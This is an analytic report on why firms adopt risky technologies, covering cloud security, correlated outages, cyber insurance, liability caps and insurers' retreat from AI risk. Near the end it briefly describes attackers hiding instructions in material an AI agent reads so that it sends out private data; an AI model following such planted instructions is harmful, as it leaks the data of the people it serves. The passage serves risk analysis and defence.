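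In the Computer Security Institute's 2001 survey, 40% of respondents reported that an outsider had penetrated their systems. The institute's director pointed out that intrusions took place despite firewalls. The survey counted the intrusions that organisations detected, not the ones that firewalls prevented. It therefore does not show that firewalls failed, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without them.

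Anderson explains why no company could expect complete protection. Suppose a large program contains a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but its own assumptions lead to the lower figures used here, which make the argument stronger.

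Most attackers did not need to search for new bugs, however. GAO found that after the Morris worm, intruders broke into several systems through a known flaw, and in one case the site had received the fix but had not installed it. Ordinary precautions could therefore prevent many losses, though they took time and were inconvenient. In one study GAO cites, researchers guessed up to 30% of passwords from little more than the account name. Random passwords would have been safer but harder to remember.

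Companies could also connect only in part. A firm that used the internet for email but did not take orders through it exposed less of its business, but gave up whatever it would have earned from online sales. The gap between 88% and 12.6% in Forman and colleagues' figures partly reflects such caution, since they list security and privacy among the difficulties of enhancement.

Disconnecting completely was a last resort. During the Morris worm, many sites cut themselves off from the internet. This worked in the short run but made it harder to receive the repairs. Companies that expected some attacks to succeed could pay for a backup computer centre, and some bought early insurance against computer crime.

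### Whether connecting was right

Odlyzko argues in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019) that companies were right not to worry much. He notes in the abstract, reproduced in Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019), that the world has continued to prosper and has suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that experts so often predicted. In a passage quoted in barnoldlaw's *StickyTape and Cybersecurity* (2019), he concedes that the accountants who refused to spend more on security were right, and that he was among the many observers who had criticised them.

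In the interview, he also infers from companies' behaviour that security was not very important to them. Experts have taught the basic precautions for decades, and those precautions would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, but companies did not take them. Businesses mostly face ordinary crime and mistakes, much as they did before the internet, and they spend more on protection as crime moves online.

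The measured losses broadly support him. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, with investment fraud the largest category. The total was less than 0.1% of American economic output. Many victims never report to the FBI, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to threaten the economy. Schneier (2019) cites a finding by the researcher Richard Clayton that people spend more on defending against cybercrime than they lose to it. That could mean they spend too much, or that the spending keeps losses low.

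Single attacks have also caused great damage. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) describes some past cyber losses as catastrophic. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by the US government's estimate. The loss was disastrous for the companies affected but roughly equal to what the world economy produces in an hour.

Thirty years without a giant catastrophe are good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but they don't rule out a small risk. If the chance of one had been 10% every year, there would have been only a 4% chance of getting through thirty years without one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 55%. Odlyzko expects a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" at some point, and thinks that governments should prepare for it while businesses protect themselves against everyday attacks.

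Connecting may have been right even if it carried a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. If the internet adds 2% to economic output every year, the catastrophe would have to destroy more than a year's output before the expected loss exceeded the gain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much Odlyzko's conclusion depends on the size of the benefits. A technology that had also avoided catastrophe so far, but had much smaller benefits, would be harder to defend.

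Odlyzko's argument from companies' behaviour is weaker, because a company that neglects security shows only that the losses matter little to it. Like the makers and owners of hijacked cameras, it may be leaving other people to bear the losses. He himself says companies that lost large databases of personal information misjudged the risk, and some of the harm from those breaches fell on the people whose information was stolen.

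As with DuPont's incinerator, using the technology and skipping a precaution are separate decisions. The National Research Council's committee recommended, among other things, that sellers deliver systems with the security features already switched on. It did not tell companies to stay off networks. Odlyzko makes a strong case that connecting was right, but the absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that sellers were right to leave those features off.

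### The losses companies expected

We have no internal record like DuPont's 1984 memo to show what most companies believed when they connected. Their purchases and the survey figures suggest that those who thought about security expected frequent losses that they could afford and recover from. A firm with $500 million in assets can treat a near-certain loss of $1 million a year as a cost of doing business, but no backup computer centre would save it from a disaster that took everything it owned.

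Early internet adoption is therefore weak evidence that ordinary companies knowingly accept grave danger. It is much better evidence that staying out can become such a disadvantage that even reluctant companies join. The expectation that losses would be repairable also depended partly on being able to disconnect. In 1988 a research laboratory could disconnect for two days and lose little more than staff time, but a company that had moved its orders online by 2000 could not have traded while disconnected.

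## Moving to the cloud despite security fears

A company that connected to the internet in the 1990s owned the computers that held its files. By the late 2000s, it could instead rent computing power and storage from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), an arrangement called cloud computing. Its data would then be on machines it did not control and often shared with the provider's other customers. Managers repeatedly said in surveys that this worried them, but most large European firms adopted cloud computing over the following years.

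### What managers said and what firms did

In IDC's *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008), 244 IT executives and their business colleagues rated nine possible problems with cloud services. Security ranked first by a wide margin, followed by performance and availability. Nearly 75% called security a serious concern, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Can Business, Big or Small, Really Depend on the Cloud*. CRN's *IDC* reports that the same three concerns topped the 2009 survey, which had 263 respondents. Gens (2009) noted in *New IDC IT Cloud Services Survey* that respondents cited the drawbacks more often than the benefits, with midpoints of 81% for drawbacks and 65% for benefits.

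Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* reports a larger survey from the same year, of more than 2,200 technology decision-makers in North America and Europe. About half gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using the cloud.

The adoption figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys firms with at least ten employees. The share of these firms that paid for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to the Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. By then, 85% of large firms and 52% of small and medium-sized ones were buying these services, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

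### Whether the worried firms were the ones that moved

These figures would be unremarkable if the firms that worried were not the ones that moved. Eurostat asked both users and non-users about security in its 2014 survey, which allows a partial check. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014) put use at 19%, slightly above the later figure for the same year, probably because the later series leaves out the United Kingdom. Among non-users, 37% said the risk of a security breach held them back, while 42% cited insufficient knowledge of the cloud. Among users, 39% said the risk of a breach kept them from using the cloud more, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014).

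Combining these shares gives four groups:

| Share of all firms, 2014 | Used the cloud | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk of a breach | 7% | 30% |
| Did not name it | 12% | 51% |

Firms that named the risk were about as likely to use the cloud as firms that did not (about 20% against 18.5%). Large firms were, if anything, more worried than smaller ones. Saran (2014), in *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe*, reports that 57% of large firms cited breaches, against 38% of smaller firms, although large firms used the public cloud twice as often. The 57% and 38% figures cover only firms already using the cloud, according to a chart caption in *Combining Usability and Privacy Protection in Free-Access Public Cloud Storage Servers* (2016).

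The two groups answered slightly different questions, though. A worried firm could also move some things to the cloud and keep others in-house. In 2014, 66% of cloud users kept their email in the cloud and 53% stored files there. Fear may have affected how much firms moved more than whether they moved, much as companies in 2000 used the internet for email but hesitated to take orders through it.

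The 2025 figures are stronger evidence for large firms than for small ones. If 57% of all large firms shared the worry in 2014, and 85% were using the cloud by 2025, then at least 42% worried first and used it later. Among smaller firms, those that never named the risk could account for all the adoption. Some of the worried firms also changed their minds. *A survey study on major technical barriers affecting the decision to adopt* (2017), which reviews industry surveys, cites later results in which 56% saw the cloud as a way to improve security.

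### Why a worried firm might still move

The cloud's benefits were immediately visible. In 2008, IDC's respondents ranked speed and ease of deployment as its greatest benefit. In 2009, during the recession, paying only for what they used came narrowly first. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that cost and flexibility made the move compelling for many small firms, even though they worried about confidentiality and about who would be liable for incidents. The people who benefited were also not always the ones worried about the risks. IDC describes sales managers who, frustrated by slow IT departments, signed up for online software themselves.

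A firm also had to compare the cloud with its own security, which was often poor. Suppose a breach would cost $2 million, and the annual chance of one is 4% on the firm's own servers and 3% in the cloud. The firm can expect to lose $60,000 a year in the cloud, and it may sincerely call this its greatest concern about moving, but it would expect to lose $80,000 on its own servers. Δp in the decision rule is negative, so the firm should move even if the cloud costs the same. Many firms could plausibly be in this position. According to Eurostat, as late as 2024 only 36% of EU businesses had documents setting out their security measures, and 22% had suffered an incident such as an outage or a loss of data.

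Firms that moved to the cloud handed over only part of the security work. The provider protects the buildings, machines and basic software, but the customer still decides who may open which files and how its own firewall is set up. A manager impressed by the provider's security could easily give too little attention to the firm's own responsibilities.

Cloud providers also took on little of the cost of failure. *An Analysis of the Cloud Computing Security Problem* (2016) lists the lack of security guarantees in providers' contracts among the reasons customers were afraid. AWS's standard customer agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most 4% of its loss. Amazon has ample assets, but the contract leaves it, like a judgment-proof firm, liable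 for little of this customer's loss.

Customers accept terms that limit compensation partly because few are big enough to negotiate, and partly because a provider that promised full compensation would have to charge far more. Providers still have reputations to protect, but this restrains them less when customers cannot easily leave. In 2009, Gens's respondents already worried that it would be hard to bring their systems back in-house.

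Finally, a manager who chose the same provider as everyone else had less to explain if it failed. Anderson noticed in 2001 that managers bought flawed products from well-known suppliers for this reason. The excuse gets stronger as more firms choose the same provider.

### Whether the fear came true

Two studies of American hospitals have conflicting findings on what happened after the move to the cloud. In *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024) used data from 2011 to 2017 and found that hospitals that adopted cloud applications were less likely to suffer a data breach, a result they call preliminary.

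In *Dark Clouds on the Horizon*, Li, Kettinger and Yoo (2024) compared the early and later effects of moving to cloud storage on hospital data breaches. Soon after the move, hospitals had more breaches by outsiders and more accidental breaches by their own staff. The increase in outside breaches faded until it was no longer statistically detectable, and in the long run accidental breaches became rarer than they would have been without the cloud. Deliberate breaches by insiders showed no clear change. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by managers' limited attention, which goes mainly to making the new system work just after the move.

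Both results could be right, since one concerns applications and the other storage, and an average over several years can hide early problems. Hospitals that chose the cloud may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully control for.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, studied the cost, not the frequency, of cyber incidents. They used data on 3,705 incidents at American organisations, from accidental software failures to thefts. Incidents cost less in sectors where more firms relied heavily on the cloud, by about 4% for each additional percentage point of such firms. The link was statistically clear only after they accounted for how much of each sector's information was digital, and they do not claim that the cloud caused the lower costs.

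They also found two reasons for caution. The saving shrank towards zero for the most expensive incidents, and incidents that hit several organisations at once cost more, especially when the firms came from sectors that used the cloud heavily.

On this evidence, the typical firm's fear of the cloud was exaggerated, except about the first years after a move, though it was reasonable for a firm that moved carelessly.

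### The Capital One breach

Capital One, a large American bank, stored its credit card applicants' details on AWS. In 2019 Paige Thompson, an engineer who had left Amazon more than two years earlier, copied the data of 98 million Americans. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeal court's ruling on the sentence, Thompson wrote a program to scan millions of AWS addresses for weaknesses. Finextra's *Appeals court rules Capital One hacker's sentence was too light* explains that the program searched for customers with misconfigured firewalls. When it found one, Thompson could request security credentials from the customer's system and log in with them.

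The bank did not discover the theft itself. Thompson sent messages about it to a security professional, who told Capital One.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) said that the bank had moved major operations to the public cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and had been slow to correct the problem. According to National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*, the bank's internal auditors had found some of the weaknesses, but the board did not make managers fix them.

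Amazon's responsibility is harder to judge. Its service handed over the credentials because the misconfigured firewall had passed on a request that looked legitimate. In November 2019 Amazon released a version of the service that is much harder to exploit in this way, but it left the old version available to customers. A change by Amazon could have protected customers who made Capital One's mistake, which illustrates Tsoy's point that some suppliers can prevent errors more cheaply than the firms that use their products.

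No court decided the question. Victims sued Capital One and Amazon, but the parties settled while the judge was still considering both companies' requests to rule without a trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, and both companies denied liability, according to American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*. The settlement also released Amazon from the claims (Edwards, 2021).

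Capital One paid $270 million in total, including the fine, or about $2.75 for each American affected. It had first expected the incident to cost up to $150 million, according to ORX News. The fine went to the US Treasury. The victims' lawyers asked for about $66 million of the settlement in fees and expenses, which would have left $1.27 for each victim if all had claimed. Only hundreds of thousands did, and the lawyers expected those with valid claims for out-of-pocket losses to recover almost all of them. Thompson spent about 100 days in custody. The appeal court threw out Thompson's sentence as too light, but the trial judge imposed it again and kept an order to repay $40.7 million, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

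Capital One paid more quickly than DuPont, and nobody could dispute its connection to the harm. Even so, the $270 million it paid was less than 1% of its 2019 revenue. A bank that put the chance of such a breach at 2% a year would expect it to cost an average of $5.4 million a year, and moving much of its computing to the cloud could well save more than that.

The same program obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30 of them, including Capital One. They had separate IT departments, but they rented from the same provider and could make the same mistake, so Thompson only had to write the program once.

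### How safer firms can add up to a greater danger

A correlated loss is damage that hits many firms at once because they rely on the same supplier, software or model. Such losses can grow even as the risk to each firm falls.

Suppose 100 firms run their own servers, and each has a 2% chance a year of an outage that costs it $1 million. The outages are independent, so in most years one to three firms have one. The firms then all move to one provider, which has only a 1% chance a year of an outage, but its outage would affect all 100 firms at once.

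If one airline or bank is down, its customers can go to another, but if all are down, they have nowhere to go. Suppose being stranded costs them $300 million.

| Per year | Own servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to each firm | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss to all firms | $2 million | $1 million |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss to stranded customers | Almost nothing | $3 million |
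| Total expected loss | About $2 million | $4 million |

Each firm has made a sound choice and halved its own risk, but the total expected loss has doubled. On average, each firm's move saves it $10,000 and adds $30,000 to customers' expected losses. A firm that went back to its own servers would double its risk, and the other 99 would still fail together. A shared provider is not always a mistake, because if stranded customers lost less than $100 million, the firms' savings would exceed customers' expected losses.

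Firms could reduce the danger by dividing themselves between two providers. The chance that all 100 fail at once would then be 1 in 10,000, if the providers fail independently. Firms have mixed incentives to do this. A firm that stays open while its rivals are down can win their customers, but a firm that fails alone loses customers to its rivals that it might have kept if they had all failed together.

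Regulators have worried particularly about banks' reliance on outside providers. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned of financial institutions' "excessive dependence" on them, The Stack reports. Aldasoro and colleagues raise the same concern about the small number of cloud providers, and expect the risk of extreme losses to grow as firms rely on them more. This concentration is also a problem for insurers, who depend on customers not all suffering losses at once.

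### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Firms install CrowdStrike's Falcon software to protect their computers from attack. It runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent updates over the internet, so that every customer is protected against a new threat at about the same time. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and crash again whenever they restarted. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

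Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They were concentrated in airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations, so the damage was far out of proportion to their number. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost a total of $5.4 billion, or roughly $43 million each, not counting Microsoft. The estimate leaves out losses to smaller firms, firms abroad, and stranded passengers and patients.

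These firms were not reckless to buy a well-regarded product as a precaution, and it may have saved many of them from attacks. But because they all bought the same one, a mistake by its supplier could affect all their computers.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to an amount in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed. Delta sued for gross negligence, a claim to which such a limit may not apply, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed that claim to proceed. CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and more flexible terms, which cost the company far less than its customers had lost.

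### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The fears of 2008 were about availability as well as security, with some reason. That February, a two-hour AWS outage had already cut off the New York Times's access to its archive, as SupplyChainBrain noted. A much larger outage hit AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia on 20 October 2025.

According to Amazon, the outage began in the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at once, and one deleted the entry that the other had just added, so other programs could no longer find the database. It was reachable again after about three hours, but many of Amazon's other services depended on it, and full recovery took about fifteen hours from the start of the outage. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks were among those affected. Some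 of the affected companies were far from Virginia and may not have known that any of their systems depended on a data centre there.

CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated that insured losses from Amazon's outage would be between $38 million and $581 million. Its estimate for CrowdStrike had been $400 million to $1.5 billion. The difference makes sense, because most of Amazon's customers recovered once Amazon had repaired its own systems, whereas each computer that CrowdStrike had disabled had to be fixed individually. Neither estimate includes uninsured losses.

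AWS compensates customers for outages with credits against their bills. Under its standard terms for the database, the credit is 10% of the month's charge if availability falls below 99.99% but stays above 99%. A three-hour outage in a 31-day month reduces availability to 99.6%, so a shop that pays $10,000 a month for the database would get a $1,000 credit, regardless of how many sales it lost.

To keep running through such an outage, a firm can keep a working copy of its systems with a second provider, or at least in another region. Each of the 100 firms in the example can expect to lose $10,000 a year from the shared provider's outages, so it would not buy a $30,000 backup. If all 100 bought one and the backups always worked, the firms would spend $3 million to prevent $4 million of expected losses, three-quarters of which their customers would otherwise bear.

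## What insurance does to the decision

Insurance can make a firm more or less likely to adopt a risky technology. It lets firms take risks they would otherwise avoid, because the insurer will pay for the damage. For example, a firm that decides a backup system is not worth the money can still insure itself against losses from an outage. But an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to charge careless clients more or turn them away.

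### How the premium changes the choice

The decision rule counts only expected money, but owners who could lose everything are often more cautious than the rule implies. Suppose the firm with $500 million in assets could earn $15 million from a technology that carries a 2% chance of a $500 million accident. The expected loss is $10 million, so adoption is worthwhile for both the firm and society, but the owners may still refuse because they fear ruin. If an insurer covers the accident for $12 million, the owners can adopt the technology and keep $3 million.

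The danger of insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. In the running example, the technology earns the firm $6 million, protects $20 million of business if the firm has rivals, and carries a 2% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The table compares the firm without insurance to the same firm under two versions of a law requiring it to insure against the full $10 billion.

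| | Firm's cost of adopting | Adopts without rivals | Adopts with rivals | Most it would pay to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | No | Yes | $5 million |
| Full cover, premium matches the risk | $200 million | No | No | $100 million |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the firm does | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

When the premium matches the risk, the firm pays for the whole expected harm and rejects the technology. When every firm pays the same premium whether or not it uses the technology, the premium doesn't affect the choice. The firm's own assets are also no longer at risk, so it adopts the technology for a $6 million gain that it would have turned down without insurance.

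Like other judgment-proof firms, this one would not voluntarily buy full cover, because it would pay $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. A smaller policy would not help it either, since the victims could still take everything it owns.

Compulsory insurance can change the decision even if the cover is much smaller than the harm. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the firm would pay a premium of $20 million and still expect to lose $10 million of its own assets. Together these exceed the $26 million that adoption is worth to a firm with rivals, so it would not adopt the technology. This works only if the insurer can tell which firms use the technology and charges them accordingly.

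### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When one of Texas's thousands of small oil and gas producers goes bankrupt, it can leave its wells unplugged, and oil and salt water may then leak into groundwater. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to guarantee payment for the clean-up. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to study what happens when firms can no longer escape such costs through bankruptcy.

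Most producers complied by buying a surety bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the producer does not. Boomhower (2015) reports in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, an earlier version of the study, that a bond usually cost 1% to 2.5% of its face value each year, but more than 10% to 15% for producers with weak finances or a bad safety record. A low-risk producer with five average wells might pay $330 a year, and a high-risk one $2,475. Some risky producers also had to put up collateral.

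From March 2002, each producer had to buy its bond when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, often years earlier, so firms could not choose it. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms that faced the rule at different times.

The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry in a year by five to seven percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%. Small producers that remained cut output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

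Pollution fell as well. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by 24%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

Some of the improvement came about because the worst firms left. They had 42% more violations per well than the firms that stayed. But in the 2015 version, violations also fell by 16% among the firms that stayed, against 19% overall, so more careful behaviour probably explains most of the improvement. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations barely changed, which makes sense if those firms already had enough to lose to be careful.

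The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on exit, because it mostly compares the years before and after the law, and other things may have changed between them. Surety bonds also differ from ordinary insurance in that the issuer, after paying the state, can demand its money back from the producer. The producer therefore has more reason to be careful than a firm whose insurer bears the loss.

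A company with 100 or more wells needs a bond of only $250,000, although plugging and cleaning up one abandoned well typically costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. For 100 wells, the bond would cover at most about an eighth of the cost. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds covered only one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The bond requirement changed what small producers did, as the $1 billion policy does in the example, but the public still bore most of the cost of abandoned wells.

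### The cap on nuclear liability

Texas made firms responsible for more of the harm than they would have chosen, whereas the US Congress limited their responsibility for nuclear accidents so that they would build plants. In the 1950s insurers were unwilling to take on the uncertain risks of the new technology, according to National Geographic. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the owners of a nuclear plant could owe the public after an accident. The cap helped encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

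Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all owners in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors and puts the total available at about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress must consider whether to provide more if the money runs out.

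Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The subsidy is the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap. When the cap was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The US Energy Information Administration estimated a much larger subsidy of about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, as quoted by Grist.

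The estimates differ because nobody knows the probability of a very large accident. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion, which would exceed today's cap by about $74 billion. A subsidy worth $30 million a year per reactor implies that each reactor has a 1 in 2,500 chance of such an accident each year, or roughly one accident somewhere in the United States every 26 years. The country has run about 100 reactors for decades without one, so the higher estimate seems excessive unless the worst accidents would cost several times as much as Fukushima. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the subsidy would be worth about $740,000 a year per reactor.

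Whether the Act favours the industry or the public also depends on the alternative. Full insurance would pay victims of a Fukushima-sized accident $74 billion more than the Act does. Ordinary liability might pay them less, because a plant owner with $500 million in assets could pay only that much. But the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that owners can insure their own plants for far more than the industry says it can obtain to cover damage to others, so insurers' reluctance explains the original cap better than the present one.

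The cap also weakens the link between conduct and payment. If one plant has a disaster, its owner pays no more per reactor into the shared pool than owners who did nothing wrong. The owner still has reasons to be careful, because it would lose its own plant and must satisfy a federal safety regulator. These pressures provide most of the incentive for care that the premium provides in the example. The shared pool does give each owner a financial reason to care about the safety of everyone else's plants.

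### Cyber insurance

Insurers started selling separate policies for internet risks in the late 1990s. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, by Woods and Wolff, gives mixed evidence on whether insurers made their clients safer.

Early insurers knew little about how often attacks happened. One executive at AIG, a large American insurer, recalled that the company priced shutdowns from attacks by comparing them to fires, and called the result "a complete guess". But many insurers sent auditors to examine their clients, and AIG offered a 25% discount to firms whose security an outside body had certified. In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

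Once cyber insurance proved profitable and more insurers entered the market, insurers replaced audits with questionnaires. Clients chose the insurers that had the shortest questionnaires and demanded the fewest precautions. In 2018 the median loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out on claims) of the largest cyber insurers in the United States was only 23.4%, so they had little reason to be strict. They did influence what clients did after an attack, by supplying lawyers and technicians, because lawsuits over stolen data were their largest expense.

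Then criminals turned to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. By 2021 the median loss ratio had reached 76.9%, even though insurers had raised their prices sharply. Insurers began scanning clients' networks from outside, and some refused cover to firms without basic protections, such as a second login step. One company said warning clients about exposed systems had cut its ransomware claims by 65% between April and September 2020. Loss ratios stabilised in 2022, but Woods and Wolff caution that this may be because the war in Ukraine disrupted the criminals. A lower ratio may also reflect higher premiums rather than fewer attacks.

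Bond issuers in Texas also competed for customers, but they could look up a producer's wells and safety record and recover their payouts from the producer. Cyber insurers had to rely on what clients reported about themselves and could not pass on the loss. Moral hazard was therefore a larger problem in cyber insurance, and competition made it worse by rewarding insurers that asked fewer questions.

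Security companies have tried another approach by guaranteeing their own products. They can see how customers use the products, and their guarantees set much more detailed security conditions than cyber insurance policies did. The guarantees also pay out little. Two with a headline limit of $1 million paid at most $1,000 per infected computer, so a customer would need 1,000 infected computers to claim the full amount. One salesperson boasted to a researcher that the company had never paid a claim.

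### Why shared failures are expensive to insure

Correlated losses force an insurer to hold far more money in reserve. Suppose it covers 100 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, $5 million in reserve is almost always enough. If all 100 firms use the same cloud provider and would fail together, it needs $100 million in reserve. Suppose the investors who supply the reserve want a return of 8% a year:

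| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the reserve | $0.4 million | $8 million |
| Premium per firm | $14,000 | $90,000 |

Each firm expects to lose $10,000 a year in both cases, but few would pay $90,000 to insure against it. The insurer can spread the risk by also insuring firms that use other providers, or by buying its own insurance from reinsurers. Woods and Wolff report that by January 2021 cyber insurers were passing on 46% of their premiums to reinsurers. Reinsurance helps less when the reinsurers' other customers depend on the same provider.

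Insurers therefore limit how much cover they offer. Before its 2013 data breach, the American retailer Target had bought $100 million of cover from several insurers, and others had refused to sell it more. Specialist policies now pay a fixed sum if a named cloud provider goes down, in some cases after only an hour, whereas ordinary cyber policies typically require an outage of at least eight hours. The specialist policies exclude events such as war, and their limits are usually between $100,000 and $5 million. Woods and Wolff also note that cloud providers spread their data centres across many places and that no provider had yet lost all of them at once, so an outage will not necessarily affect all of a provider's clients.

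### The exclusion of AI

Most companies' insurance policies did not mention AI when it began to spread, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), argues that most of the risk from AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) falls under such policies.

Insurers have begun to remove coverage for AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI that year, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Wording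 proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could trigger the exclusion by asserting that a firm had used AI. Insurers may choose not to use the exclusions regulators have approved. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

CSIS attributes the retreat partly to the fact that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or how carefully they use them. Without that information, insurers cannot charge careless firms more, and the firms with the most dangerous uses are the most eager to buy cover. The other main difficulty is correlated loss. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model could therefore produce claims from thousands of firms at once.

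*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mapped 55 classes of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each combination, three people judged from public documents whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. The paper found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Munich Re, for instance, emphasised models that become less accurate over time, while Coalition emphasised fraud using faked voices and video.

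Leung and colleagues argue that some risks need better controls before anyone should insure them. One is an AI system that can read private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages out, because an attacker can hide instructions in the material that make the system send out the data. They consider the failure of a widely shared model the clearest new problem for insurers. Their map of insurance cover probably overstates what is available, since they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's publicity named it, even though the contract might cover less. They acknowledge that a stricter test would find substantially less cover.

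### Insurers as regulators of frontier AI

Some scholars want governments to use insurers as a kind of private regulator for AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out two conditions for this to reduce harm. First, there must be a distortion for insurance to correct, such as firms too small to pay for the damage they cause, competitive pressure, or overconfident managers. Second, insurers must be willing and able to reduce losses by more than moral hazard increases them, which depends on the kind of risk, client and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

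Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because customers already punish firms for faulty products. For frontier AI, Trout recommends a law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialist insurer they own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

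The history of cyber insurance supports the idea of a single insurer, since its clients could not switch to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire. Shared ownership would also give each developer a reason to watch the others, as in the nuclear pool. But developers that own their insurer might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout would bar developers from insuring solely through their own subsidiaries, because that would leave the risk inside the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored such subsidiaries, according to CSIS.

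Pricing is a harder problem. In the running example, full cover stops adoption because the insurer knows that the risk is 2%. If it mistakenly estimated 0.2%, the premium would be $20 million and a firm with rivals would adopt despite the danger. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% one, though tests of the models might help.

The sums available are also small. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 3% of the loss in the example. CSIS proposes a government backstop for the largest losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, along with a shared database of incidents and licensed organisations to check how firms manage AI. The checks would give insurers information they lack, whereas a backstop alone would mainly increase moral hazard. CSIS also notes that the nuclear scheme covers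 a small number of plants at known sites under one regulator, which are much easier to supervise than the firms that use AI.

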